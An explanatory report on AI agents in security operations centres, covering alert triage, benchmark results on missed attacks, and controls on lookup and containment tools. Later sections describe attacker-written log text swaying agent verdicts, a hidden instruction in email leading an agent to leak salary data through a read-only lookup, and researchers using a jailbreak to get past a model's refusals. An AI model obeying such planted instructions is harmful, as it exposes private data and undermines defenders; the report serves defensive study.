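# AI agents in security operations centres: shared tool access and human oversight

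## How a security operations centre works and where AI agents fit

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them, along with the technology it uses. Large organisations usually run their own, while smaller ones often pay a contractor. SOCs have begun to use AI agents, which are language models that choose and call software tools in a loop to complete a task. Some of these agents only look up information, but others can lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network. When agents can take such actions, it matters who authorised them to do so, who checks their work, and whether anyone can reconstruct what they did.

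### One alert, from log to recovery

The running example is an invented case. At 02:14, a payroll clerk's account signs in from a new country and creates a rule that forwards copies of incoming mail to an outside address. A thief with the clerk's password would do this to read payroll mail unnoticed, but the clerk might also do it to keep up with work while on holiday. At that point, nobody in the SOC knows which explanation is correct.

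Both events leave log entries. The identity system, which handles sign-ins, records the account, time, network address and outcome, and the mail system records the new rule. The SOC collects entries like these in its SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores logs, makes them searchable and checks them against detection rules that an engineer or a vendor wrote in advance. A detection rule for this case might match a successful sign-in from a country new to the account, followed within thirty minutes by a new forwarding rule to an outside address. When the entries match, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice that an event may be malicious.

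Alerts also come from EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on each computer that records activity and can isolate the machine from the network. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the tenth annual survey by the security training organisation SANS, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts as prompting their SOC teams to act, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users.

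The analyst then performs triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. To inform that decision, the analyst looks up facts without changing anything, a step called enrichment. These facts include who owns the network address, whether the clerk has used this device before, and whether the clerk is on leave. If they don't settle the decision, investigators must establish how the intruder got in, which messages they read, and whether other accounts signed in from the same address. The EDR records from the clerk's laptop may show a program that steals passwords.

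Containment is any action that limits the attack, such as disabling the account or isolating the laptop. It often comes before the investigation is complete, because an intruder goes on reading mail while the analyst gathers evidence. But if the SOC acts this early and the clerk really is on holiday, it has locked out a legitimate user. This is wrongful containment, and it can do real damage on the day before salaries go out. Recovery then involves setting a new password, checking for altered bank details and restoring access. Someone also has to delete the forwarding rule, because in common mail systems it survives a password change.

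### Who reads the alerts, and why they cannot read them all

Many SOCs divide analysts into tiers. Tier 1 watches the queue and triages alerts. Tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates and either decides on containment or recommends it. Tier 3, made up of the most experienced analysts, handles the worst incidents, hunts for intruders that no rule has caught, and often writes the detection rules. Small teams merge these roles, and at night a single on-call analyst may fill all of them. According to Crowley, organisations often hand monitoring to an outside firm, either to cover off-hours or to act as a first line that escalates to internal staff. The person who first sees the payroll alert may therefore work for another company and know nothing about the clerk's travel plans.

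The queue is long because attacks are rare among a large number of ordinary events, a problem that better rules only partly solve. Suppose an organisation records 200,000 sign-ins a day, of which five are hostile. A rule that catches all five and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest produces about 200 false alerts, so about one alert in forty is real. That is a good rule, and a SOC may run hundreds of rules. Engineers could tighten it to reduce false alerts, but they would risk missing some of the five hostile sign-ins, and missing an intruder usually does more harm than spending a quarter of an hour on a false alert.

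Published counts of daily alerts differ by a factor of a hundred. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS paper (Fuchs, 2026), reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 a day and that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* gives a figure of more than 10,000. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security, found a median of roughly 100. Organisations differ in size, and some probably count every raw alert while others count merged cases.

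This difference in alert counts changes the argument for automation. At an assumed ten minutes per alert, 3,000 alerts a day take 500 hours of work, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts, and no ordinary SOC has that many people. A hundred alerts take about 17 hours, which two analysts could nearly manage if they did nothing else. High counts therefore certainly overload a SOC, but whether low counts do depends on staffing. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 IT and security practitioners, which found that organisations investigate 37% of their daily alerts. Crogl commissioned the study and sells an AI platform for this work. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) notes this commercial interest but adds that the data agree with what practitioners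 have said for years.

### From playbook to agent

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. Their usual instrument is the playbook, a fixed sequence of response steps that someone writes in advance and automation software runs. For the payroll alert it might go like this:

1. Look up the reputation of the network address.
2. If the address is on a blocklist, disable the account and notify the on-call analyst.
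3. If it is not, open a ticket for the morning shift.

Anyone can read this playbook beforehand and know what it will do, because the same input always leads to the same steps. But it handles only the cases its author foresaw. Suppose the address is on no blocklist but belongs to a company that rents out servers, and three other payroll accounts have signed in from it since midnight. The playbook has no step that searches for other accounts, so it opens a ticket and stops.

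An AI agent starts with the alert, a set of instructions and a list of available tools. The model issues a tool call, a structured request that other software checks and carries out, such as a request for the account's sign-ins over the past month. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next call. A sensible next call would search for other accounts that used the address if it belongs to a server-rental company, or check the leave calendar if it belongs to a hotel. This process repeats until the model writes a conclusion or reaches a limit on time or steps.

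The analyst firm Gartner draws the same contrast in *Innovation Insight: AI SOC Agents*, an October 2025 research note republished by the security vendor Sangfor. Gartner describes agents as adding context to an alert dynamically, while playbooks do so statically. It also calls the claimed benefits "mostly unproven" and warns of invented facts and wrong assumptions. Another drawback of the design is that nobody can read an agent's branches before it runs, and two runs on the same alert may take different routes, so a SOC has to review past runs to know how its agent behaves.

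The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives guidance on securing agentic AI systems in any organisation. Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued it jointly in May 2026. It defines an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret a situation, make decisions and take actions.

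### Assistants, investigators and actors

Vendors call products with very different powers "agents". Some are assistants, which answer an analyst's questions. For example, the analyst asks for the clerk's recent sign-ins, the model turns the request into a SIEM query and summarises the result, and the analyst decides what to ask next.

An investigating agent starts without prompting when the alert arrives, looks up information across several systems, and delivers a verdict with the evidence for it. It cannot disable anything, but if it closes the alert for a real attack as harmless and nobody looks again, the intruder stays in the mailbox.

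An acting agent can also carry out containment. Gartner's note lists incident-specific containment advice among the uses, and some products also execute that advice through connections to other systems. Technically, the step from investigating to acting can be small, since it may only require adding one tool to the same model and loop. But the clerk could then be locked out of their account, when an investigation alone would only have added a note to a file.

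In the payroll case the SOC has three agents and one on-call analyst:

- The triage agent picks up the alert, makes the first lookups, and closes or escalates it.
- The investigation agent works out what happened and how far it reaches.
- The response agent can disable the account, end its open sessions or isolate the laptop.
- The analyst can do all of this by hand, can overrule the agents, and answers for the result.

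All four share one case record and use the same SIEM, identity system, mail system and EDR. By 02:20 the investigation agent may still be reading sign-in logs from an account that the response agent is about to disable, while the analyst, who has just woken up, tries to ring the clerk. A 2026 SANS Institute blog post describes the usual view of how such work should be divided, in which AI processes large amounts of data and runs flexible automation, while people make the critical decisions, approve high-stakes actions and verify important results. The payroll SOC nominally follows this division, but whether it does so in practice depends on which actions wait for the analyst and how much the analyst can take in at that hour.

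### How widely SOCs use agents

The newest broad survey of SOC practitioners, by Crowley, was published in June 2026 and has 444 qualified responses from people who work in monitoring or security operations. Horizon3.ai, a security vendor, sponsored it. When asked "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?", 36% answered yes and 43% said the tools are "not part of the defined workflow, but we are using them". The rest said that their SOC prohibits such tools, or did not know.

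Together, the first two groups make up the survey's headline figure of 79%. This is only an upper limit on the use of agents, because "AI/ML" also covers the statistical anomaly detection that security products have contained for years and analysts pasting log entries into a chatbot. A year earlier, SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) ranked AI and machine learning last in its list for satisfaction with tools, so use does not imply satisfaction.

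A sister survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), distinguishes experimental use of AI from production use. It reports that 78% of practitioners actively use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Those users also described how mature their deployment was, and the last column below converts their answers into shares of all respondents.

| Stage, with the survey's gloss | Share of AI users | Approximate share of all respondents |
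|---|---|---|
| Experimental or pilot ("testing in limited scopes") | 21% | 16% |
| Early production ("deployed but not essential") | 33% | 26% |
| Mature production ("integrated into daily operations") | 27% | 21% |
| Mission-critical (failure would have massive impact) | 11% | 9% |
| Fully autonomous ("very little oversight") | 7% | 5% |

About a fifth of AI users are still testing it, and a third use AI that they could switch off without much loss. The question again covers all kinds of security AI. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI agents to SOCs, though the results do not make the industry's products look especially good.

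Surveys that ask specifically about AI agents tend to count testing and use together. In the 2026 security report by ETR, a technology research firm, 37% of organisations had deployed AI agents for cybersecurity tasks or were actively testing them, up from 27% the year before. A 2025 Gartner survey, quoted by MSSP Alert, found that 42% of cybersecurity leaders were piloting or using agents for threat detection and response. Kohgadai reports the two separately, with 40% of respondents running AI in their SOC and 56% evaluating or piloting it, but that question concerns AI in general and the survey comes from a vendor.

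Gartner's estimate for June 2026 is far lower. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* reports that Gartner puts the market penetration of AI SOC agents, meaning stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools, at 1% to 5%, and that of assistants built into existing products at 20% to 50%. Dropzone AI sells AI SOC agents, so it has little reason to understate their adoption.

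The gap between 1–5% and 37% comes partly from counting trials and probably also from how products are labelled. Dropzone AI also reports Gartner's observation that many features sold as "AI agents" are really assistants, and buyers who believe the label will answer surveys incorrectly. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, notes that some respondents may have misidentified the types of AI they use. The most likely interpretation is that most SOCs now use AI somewhere, that much of it consists of assistants, and that stand-alone agents in daily production remain uncommon.

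Adoption is also weak evidence of benefit. The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report surveyed roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% said some value or none. These ratings are self-reported. The nearest figure for agents that contain attacks without waiting for a person is Bromiley's finding that 7% of AI users have "fully autonomous" deployments, but that group may include systems that never act on accounts.

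## How agents investigate alerts and how often they are wrong

An agent investigates an alert in a loop, where each search depends on what the last one returned, so one badly aimed search can change the verdict. In an October 2026 study, agents that ran on the same model and saw the same alerts missed between 3% and 70% of the attacks, depending on how their designers had set up this loop.

### The investigation loop step by step

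Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small version of the loop that shows its parts clearly:

1. Ordinary software runs an overview query on the network logs, which counts events and alerts and lists the busiest addresses.
2. The model reads the alert and the overview. It picks up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and must add a keyword search of the text logs.
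3. Software checks these requests, restricts them to a time window and a handful of rows, and runs them.
4. A fresh call to the model summarises the results.
5. Another call reads only that summary and answers "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "requires further investigation". The last answer sends the case round the loop a second and final time.

The verdict in step 5 rests entirely on the summary, so any detail that the summary leaves out is lost.

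The test alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times each on logs from a half-hour in which an intruder attacked a web server, and 100 times each on logs from a quiet half-hour on the same server. When the models were given only the alert and the overview, none ever classified the attack as malicious. Two models answered "uncertain" in at least 99% of runs, one always answered "benign", and one gave a mix of the two answers. With the searches, the four models answered "malicious" in 81% to 100% of the attack runs. Some of the decisive evidence, such as 286 failed logins for a single user, was in text logs that the overview did not cover.

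On the quiet logs, the models wrongly reported an attack in only 2 of 400 runs, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 of its quiet runs and would have left them all to an analyst. All these runs reuse the same two half-hours of logs, so the percentages mostly show how consistently a model judges one case and are poor evidence of how often it would be wrong on a varied queue of alerts.

Real investigations take more steps. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) gave agents a database of 57 log tables from a fictional company without telling them how the tables were laid out. One question asked for an account's security identifier. The shortest solution takes two queries, one to find the user's ID and one to look up the identifier with it. An agent running on GPT-4o found the user's ID in the sign-in logs, then searched two email logs for a message number, and reached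 the right answer from there. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated closely with the final score (0.86), so much of the difficulty lies in writing valid queries. Scores rose steeply as the number of turns increased from 5 to 15, then flattened between 15 and 25.

### One agent or a divided team

A designer can give the whole loop to one agent or split it among several. Wei, Tay and colleagues tested a split design in *CORTEX* (October 2025). One agent manages the process, and another sorts each alert into a workflow, such as unusual logins or new user accounts. That workflow's agents fetch the evidence, and a last agent combines their findings into a report. If any workflow escalates the alert, the system escalates it.

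The comparison used investigations from real SOCs, and the single agent had the same tools and limit on calls as the other design. Wei and colleagues scored both designs with F1, which combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that should have been escalated) and recall (the share of alerts that should have been escalated that the system did escalate). F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a system needs both to be high to get a high score.

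| | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on alerts that needed action | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Tool calls per alert | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens (word fragments) per alert | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 44.6 seconds | 152.4 seconds |

The split design performed better but took more than three times as long. An extra 108 seconds matters little for most alerts, though it gives an intruder who is already reading mail more time to continue.

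The reason CORTEX did better is less clear. Its designers set escalation rules in its workflows by hand, while the single agent worked from general instructions and examples, so the gain may owe as much to the rules as to the division of labour. Some of these rules resemble a playbook. The rule for Office 365 logins escalates an alert only if its risk score exceeds 1,000 and the account has other recent high-risk activity. The payroll sign-in could have a very high score and still fail that test if the thief had only just got into the account and no other workflow matched.

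Wei and colleagues also report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. A false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless alerts that a system escalates. They compute it from wrong "non-actionable" verdicts, which, read literally, are alerts that the system should not have closed, so the figures are not comparable with other studies' rates. They name recall as a measure but report no value, so the share of attacks that CORTEX missed is unknown. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

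### ALERT-BENCH: 1,247 alerts and a live SIEM

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured missed attacks directly, using a test called ALERT-BENCH. The researchers replayed logs from a public research dataset in time order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts by its own rules. The dataset marks which events belonged to an attack, so the researchers could label each alert and hide the label from the agents. An agent received one alert and a fixed set of search tools, and had to find everything else itself before closing or escalating the alert.

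The main sample holds 1,247 alerts from four days, of which 225 belong to an attack. Most of the other 1,022 are for successful mail logins, generic intrusion-detection events or the start of encrypted connections. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent on every alert, for 6,235 investigations in all. Each used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Most tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed |
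|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few lookups, then decides in one pass | 3 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 51% (average with Self-Refine) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict, revises it | 7 | 51% (average with ReAct) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 70.2% |

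The 51% is calculated by subtraction. The five approaches missed 602 attack alerts in total, which leaves 231 for ReAct and Self-Refine combined. The simplest approach did best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,100 per alert, while Chain-of-Verification did worst and used about 33,400. Ranking the approaches by analyst workload alone would have given the wrong order, because Self-Consistency sent analysts the fewest alerts (8.5% of the total) but closed more than half of the attacks.

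The evidence needed to recognise an attack was mostly available. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches. It was also possible to tell attack alerts from ordinary events. The researchers found only three attack log lines that matched a harmless line exactly, apart from the time and process number.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues read the record of every investigation and found three habits behind the errors.

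**Agents took an empty search as a sign of innocence.** Suppose the triage agent finds no mail forwarded from the clerk's account to the outside address. This does not clear the clerk, because the forwarding rule may be only four minutes old, with no new mail since. In the study, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Of the 602 misses, 211 followed an investigation that had retrieved nothing.

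The habit of closing alerts when an investigation finds no records persists because it usually looks right. Of 1,148 such closures, 937 were correct and 211 (18.4%) dismissed attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an agent that closed alerts at random would have been wrong about as often. In this data, finding no records was not evidence that an alert was harmless.

This is a correlation, and an attack that leaves few traces near the alert may be hard both to search for and to recognise. Still, the choice of search clearly mattered. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers (85 and 79). ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches found no records far more often.

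**Self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected.** Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had retrieved no new record between the two verdicts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed many correct escalations of real attacks, reducing them from 121 to 67.

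This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that reflection improved scores on ExCyTIn-Bench, but their agent reflected only after the scoring system had told it that its answer was wrong. Even with that feedback, GPT-4o gained little more from reflecting than from simply trying again. With one set of instructions, it scored 0.505 when it reflected and 0.473 when it just tried again. With another, it scored 0.563 either way. In a SOC, nobody can tell the agent at that stage that its verdict is wrong, because the investigation is meant to find that out.

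**Agents did not investigate alerts more thoroughly before closing them than before escalating them.** A missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm, so closing an alert should require more evidence. Each of the five approaches made about as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them found fewer records before closing. For example, ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

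### AIDA: separating the verdict from the challenge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to counter these habits. Its four parts all work from an Investigation Ledger, a record where they can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones.

The Strategist is a language model that plans the searches. The Executor, ordinary software with no language model, runs them and writes the results to the ledger. It records searches that failed separately from searches that found nothing. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a thesis, a proposed verdict that cites the ledger entries supporting it.

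The Adversary, another call to the model, then checks that thesis. It receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it cannot simply repeat it. Its objections may cite an entry that contradicts the thesis or a specific piece of missing evidence. The Judge then weighs both sides. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate the alert, and either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to close it. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round, up to three in total.

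The published example concerns a successful mail login. The Strategist found seven logins to one account from one internal address within three minutes, assessed this as too fast for a person, and proposed escalation with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

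On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of 225 attacks, or 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless. It averaged 4.79 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, so the extra checking now came before closures, as it should. Handling an alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The four-part design contributed less than these results suggest. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, correctly each time, but always to stop a false alarm. It never caught a real attack in an alert that the Strategist would have closed. Every investigation also ended in its first round, so the option of asking for more evidence did not affect the main result.

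A smaller test on 300 of the alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the Adversary and the Judge cut the false alarms from five to one. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come from how the Strategist searches and from its instructions, which are to treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm and to try other searches when the first return little. A SOC could already give a single agent the same instructions. The two reviewers are worth using because they reduce false alarms, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare.

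### How far the result carries

All five common approaches were tested on a single, narrow attack scenario. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two web-server rules that fire on error responses, as happens when an attacker scans a site for hidden pages or weak plug-ins. No harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Someone who knew this could write a one-line playbook, "escalate everything from these two rules", that would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The playbook would fail on a real network, where broken links and clumsy crawlers produce the same errors, but the comparison shows that the sample contains few alerts that would make a careful analyst hesitate.

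AIDA's instructions also suit this sample. They name reconnaissance and scanning and warn that the alert's own text may be the only evidence of such activity. The researchers tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that were not web scanning. Five alerts are too few for a conclusion, but nothing in the main sample shows that AIDA would handle a stolen password like the payroll clerk's.

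Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA, with its settings unchanged, on a second scenario that includes password cracking and data theft. It caught 95% of the attacks, which is evidence that the design works beyond the case they tuned it for. However, only 5.93% of the 337 alerts were attacks, so the result means AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. The second scenario also comes from the same family of datasets as the first, and the study reports no results on it for the five common approaches.

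Performance also depends on the model. With AIDA's design held fixed, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts with an F1 of 0.952, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. Newer models would probably miss fewer attacks than GPT-4.1 did under the five common approaches, but this is untested. The study did not include human analysts for comparison, so it cannot show whether 40.4% or 3.1% is better or worse than a tier 1 analyst's rate.

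### What other benchmarks measure

Several other tests are relevant to SOC work, but they set different tasks, and vendors and buyers could mistake their scores for triage accuracy. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which takes its deeper cases from platforms that train junior analysts. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions.

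| Benchmark | What the system receives | What it must produce | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | One alert and search access to a SIEM | Close or escalate | Attacks missed, false alarms |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question and a database of logs | A fact, such as an account identifier | 1 for the right answer, partial credit for steps towards it |
| SIABench, investigations | The evidence files of one incident | Answers to a series of questions | Share of questions right, incidents fully solved |
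| SIABench, triage | An alert and the matching network recording | True or false alert | Correct classifications |
| CyberSOCEval | A malware report or threat-intelligence report | The correct options from a list | Exact matches and partial overlap |

ExCyTIn-Bench is the most similar to ALERT-BENCH, because the agent has to find its own evidence. In the version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4.1, the model used for the ALERT-BENCH results, scored 0.338. The scores include partial credit, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly. An agent that gives a wrong answer can still earn 0.4 points if it found the last fact before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

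The scores also vary by type of attack. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on a case of email fraud and account takeover, the closest case in these benchmarks to the payroll alert, but 0.491 on a longer break-in that began with a phishing link. Agents also rely on detection rules written by people. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables and left only raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213.

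SIABench tests complete investigations. The best model fully solved only 8 of 25 incidents, and difficulty made a large difference. On analysis of computer memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 87% of the questions in easy cases and 33% in hard ones. GPT-5 initially refused some tasks as violations of its usage policy, and it completed them only after Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round such refusals. A SOC has to expect the same problem, since malware analysis can look like malware writing. SIABench also has a triage part with 135 alerts, each with the relevant recording attached, so agents cannot fail by searching in the wrong place, which caused many of the misses in ALERT-BENCH.

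CyberSOCEval tests whether a model can interpret a report on what a suspicious program did, or draw conclusions from a description of an attacker's methods. As *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains, a model gets the exact-match point only if it picks all the correct options and no others, while a second score rewards partial overlap. The malware prompts can be as long as 128,000 tokens, which is too long for some small models. An investigation agent needs these reading skills, but a high score doesn't show that it would find the right report.

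### When attacks are rare, most escalations are false

In the main ALERT-BENCH sample, 18% of the alerts belonged to an attack. The share in real queues is far lower, so even if the agent's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of the alerts it flagged as attacks would be false alarms.

AIDA's published figures imply a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. It caught 218 of 225 attack alerts with a precision of 0.948, so it escalated about 230 alerts in total (218 / 0.948). These included 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

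Now suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day, of which 10 are attacks, and that AIDA's error rates stay the same.

| | ALERT-BENCH sample | 10,000 alerts, 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts that AIDA escalates | 218 of 225 | 9.7 of 10 |
| Harmless alerts that AIDA escalates | 12 of 1,022 | 117 of 9,990 |
| Total escalated | 230 | 127 |
| Share of escalations that are false alarms | 5% | 92% |

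In general, if p is the share of alerts that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of escalations that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, harmless alerts outnumber attacks by so much that even a small f can make most escalations false. At the lower false-alarm rate from AIDA's second scenario, 2 in 317, about 87% of escalations would still be false.

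AIDA would still leave an analyst far better off, with 127 alerts to read instead of 10,000, and it would wrongly close a real attack only about once every three days. But twelve of every thirteen cases that reach the analyst would be false alarms, and someone who has just cleared a dozen in a row may not read the next one closely.

The calculation also shows that choosing a design involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Direct-Prompt's scores imply one false alarm among the 1,022 harmless alerts. On the same day's queue, it would escalate about 16 alerts, six of them real attacks, and mistakenly close the alerts for the other four. A vendor that advertises few false alarms, or a high share of true escalations, may be describing a system like this, so buyers also need to know the false-negative rate and how common attacks were in the test.

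Better detection rules help here as much as better agents do. The sign-in rule described earlier produced about 200 alerts a day, five of them real attacks. On those alerts, AIDA would raise two or three false alarms a day and correctly flag nearly five attacks.

### Log text that attackers write

Attackers write part of the log text that an agent reads, and Pandey and Bhujang found in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) that this text can sway the agent's verdict. The error rates given so far all come from tests that were not designed to measure this risk, and Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that hostile evidence could mislead AIDA.

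Pandey and Bhujang advise designers to treat log fields as untrusted data and to keep them apart from the agent's instructions. The system should preserve the origin of each field, so that the model and the analyst can see which parts came from outside. Before an agent closes an alert, it should have to cite the fields that support a harmless explanation. If it recommends doing nothing, the evidence should be explicit enough for ordinary software to check. For severe alerts, they would treat the model's output only as advice.

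AIDA already requires citations from the ledger, but a citation's reliability depends on the record it cites. In the payroll case, an approved leave entry in the personnel system would reasonably support closing the alert, because a thief with the clerk's mail password probably can't edit that entry. Anything the account produced after 02:14 should count for much less.

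## How agents call lookup and containment tools

A language model produces only text, so it cannot read a log or lock an account until other software turns that text into a command for the SIEM, the identity system or the EDR. A SOC can still stop a bad command at that step, regardless of the model's assessment of the alert.

### One tool call, from request to result

In the payroll case, the triage agent starts at 02:15 by looking up the clerk's recent sign-ins:

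1. The agent's software gives the model the alert and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the inputs that the tool accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, here an account and a number of days.
3. The agent's software checks the request. The tool has to exist, the inputs have to be of the right type, and this agent has to be allowed to use the tool.
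4. A connector, a piece of software written for one security product, translates the request into that product's format, attaches a login and sends it.
5. The identity system checks what that login may do, then returns either the records or an error.
6. The agent's software adds the result to the model's input, often in shortened form, and the model writes its next request.

The result shows two active sessions, one on the clerk's usual laptop and one on an unknown device in the new country. A second lookup, in the leave calendar, finds no leave for the clerk. The response agent then requests a change:

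```json
{
  "tool": "revoke_sessions",
  "arguments": {"account": "payroll-clerk-07", "case": "0214"}
}
```

This request goes through the same steps, and at 02:18 the identity system returns "success". Both sessions should now end, including the clerk's own.

The revocation call looks much like the lookup calls, since each has a tool name and a couple of inputs, so the software around the model has to treat them differently. A SOC can leave containment tools off an agent's list and reject any request for them. It can also restrict the inputs, for example by listing accounts that no agent may touch, or allow at most three revocations an hour. The identity system can also refuse the command if the connector uses a login that lacks permission. These limits hold even if the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions, whereas a line in the model's own instructions, such as "never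 disable a director's account", may not.

### What MCP standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that uses a standard format to list a product's tools, accept calls to them and return the results. Once someone has written a server for a product, any agent that supports MCP can use it, so developers don't need a separate connector for each pairing of agent and product. Each SOC still has to decide which calls to allow.

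An MCP server can label its tools to help agent software decide which calls need confirmation. A March 2026 blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four labels, which state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Agent software can then run read-only tools at once and ask for confirmation before destructive ones. By default, the standard treats an unlabelled tool as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside systems. However, many servers ship without labels, and agent software varies in how strictly it applies these defaults.

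The labels are also only hints. A server's author can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so according to the post, firm guarantees should come from network controls, sandboxes and authorisation systems. GitHub offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users switch on.

A label on one tool also can't show what an agent could do with several. The Model Context Protocol post cites software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The payroll investigation agent has the first two as soon as it opens the clerk's mailbox, since an attacker may have written some of the mail. If the agent can also check web addresses with an outside reputation service, an instruction hidden in a message could lead it to add salary data to an address and look that address up. The lookup would send the data out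 through a tool that appears only to read.

### Five containment actions and how to undo them

Even legitimate lookups can have side effects. Uploading a suspicious file to a public scanning service may expose it to the service's other customers, and opening a phishing link can alert the attacker. For most lookups, though, a mistake wastes little more than time. A mistaken containment action interrupts someone's work, and containment actions vary in how disruptive they are and how easily a SOC can reverse them. The times below are typical and vary between products.

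| Action | What it does | Whom it disrupts | How fast a SOC can undo it | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session revocation | Cancels existing sign-ins, so every device must sign in again | The user, usually for minutes | Nothing to undo; the user signs in again | Loss of unsaved work |
| Account disabling | Blocks new sign-ins to the account | The user, and any software that runs under the account | Minutes, or longer if connected systems update slowly | Missed deadlines and failed scheduled jobs |
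| Computer isolation | Cuts the machine's network connections, except to the EDR service | The user or, for a server, everyone who relies on it | Minutes, if the machine is on and can reach the EDR service | Transfers and transactions that broke off midway |
| Address blocking | Stops traffic to or from a network address or domain | Everyone who uses a service there, including unrelated services on a shared address | Minutes for one firewall, longer across many devices | Orders, calls and messages that failed during the block |
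| Email quarantine | Moves a message out of mailboxes into a holding area | Recipients who need the message | Minutes, until the system deletes held messages | Delays, and anything recipients did after reading it |

Revoking the clerk's sessions disrupts the clerk least, but it may not stop a thief. A thief who has the password can sign in again unless a second check, such as a code on the clerk's phone, blocks them. Some applications also keep accepting an already issued pass until it expires, often after about an hour. Revocation doesn't stop the forwarding rule from copying mail either. Disabling the account would keep the thief from signing in again but would also lock out the clerk.

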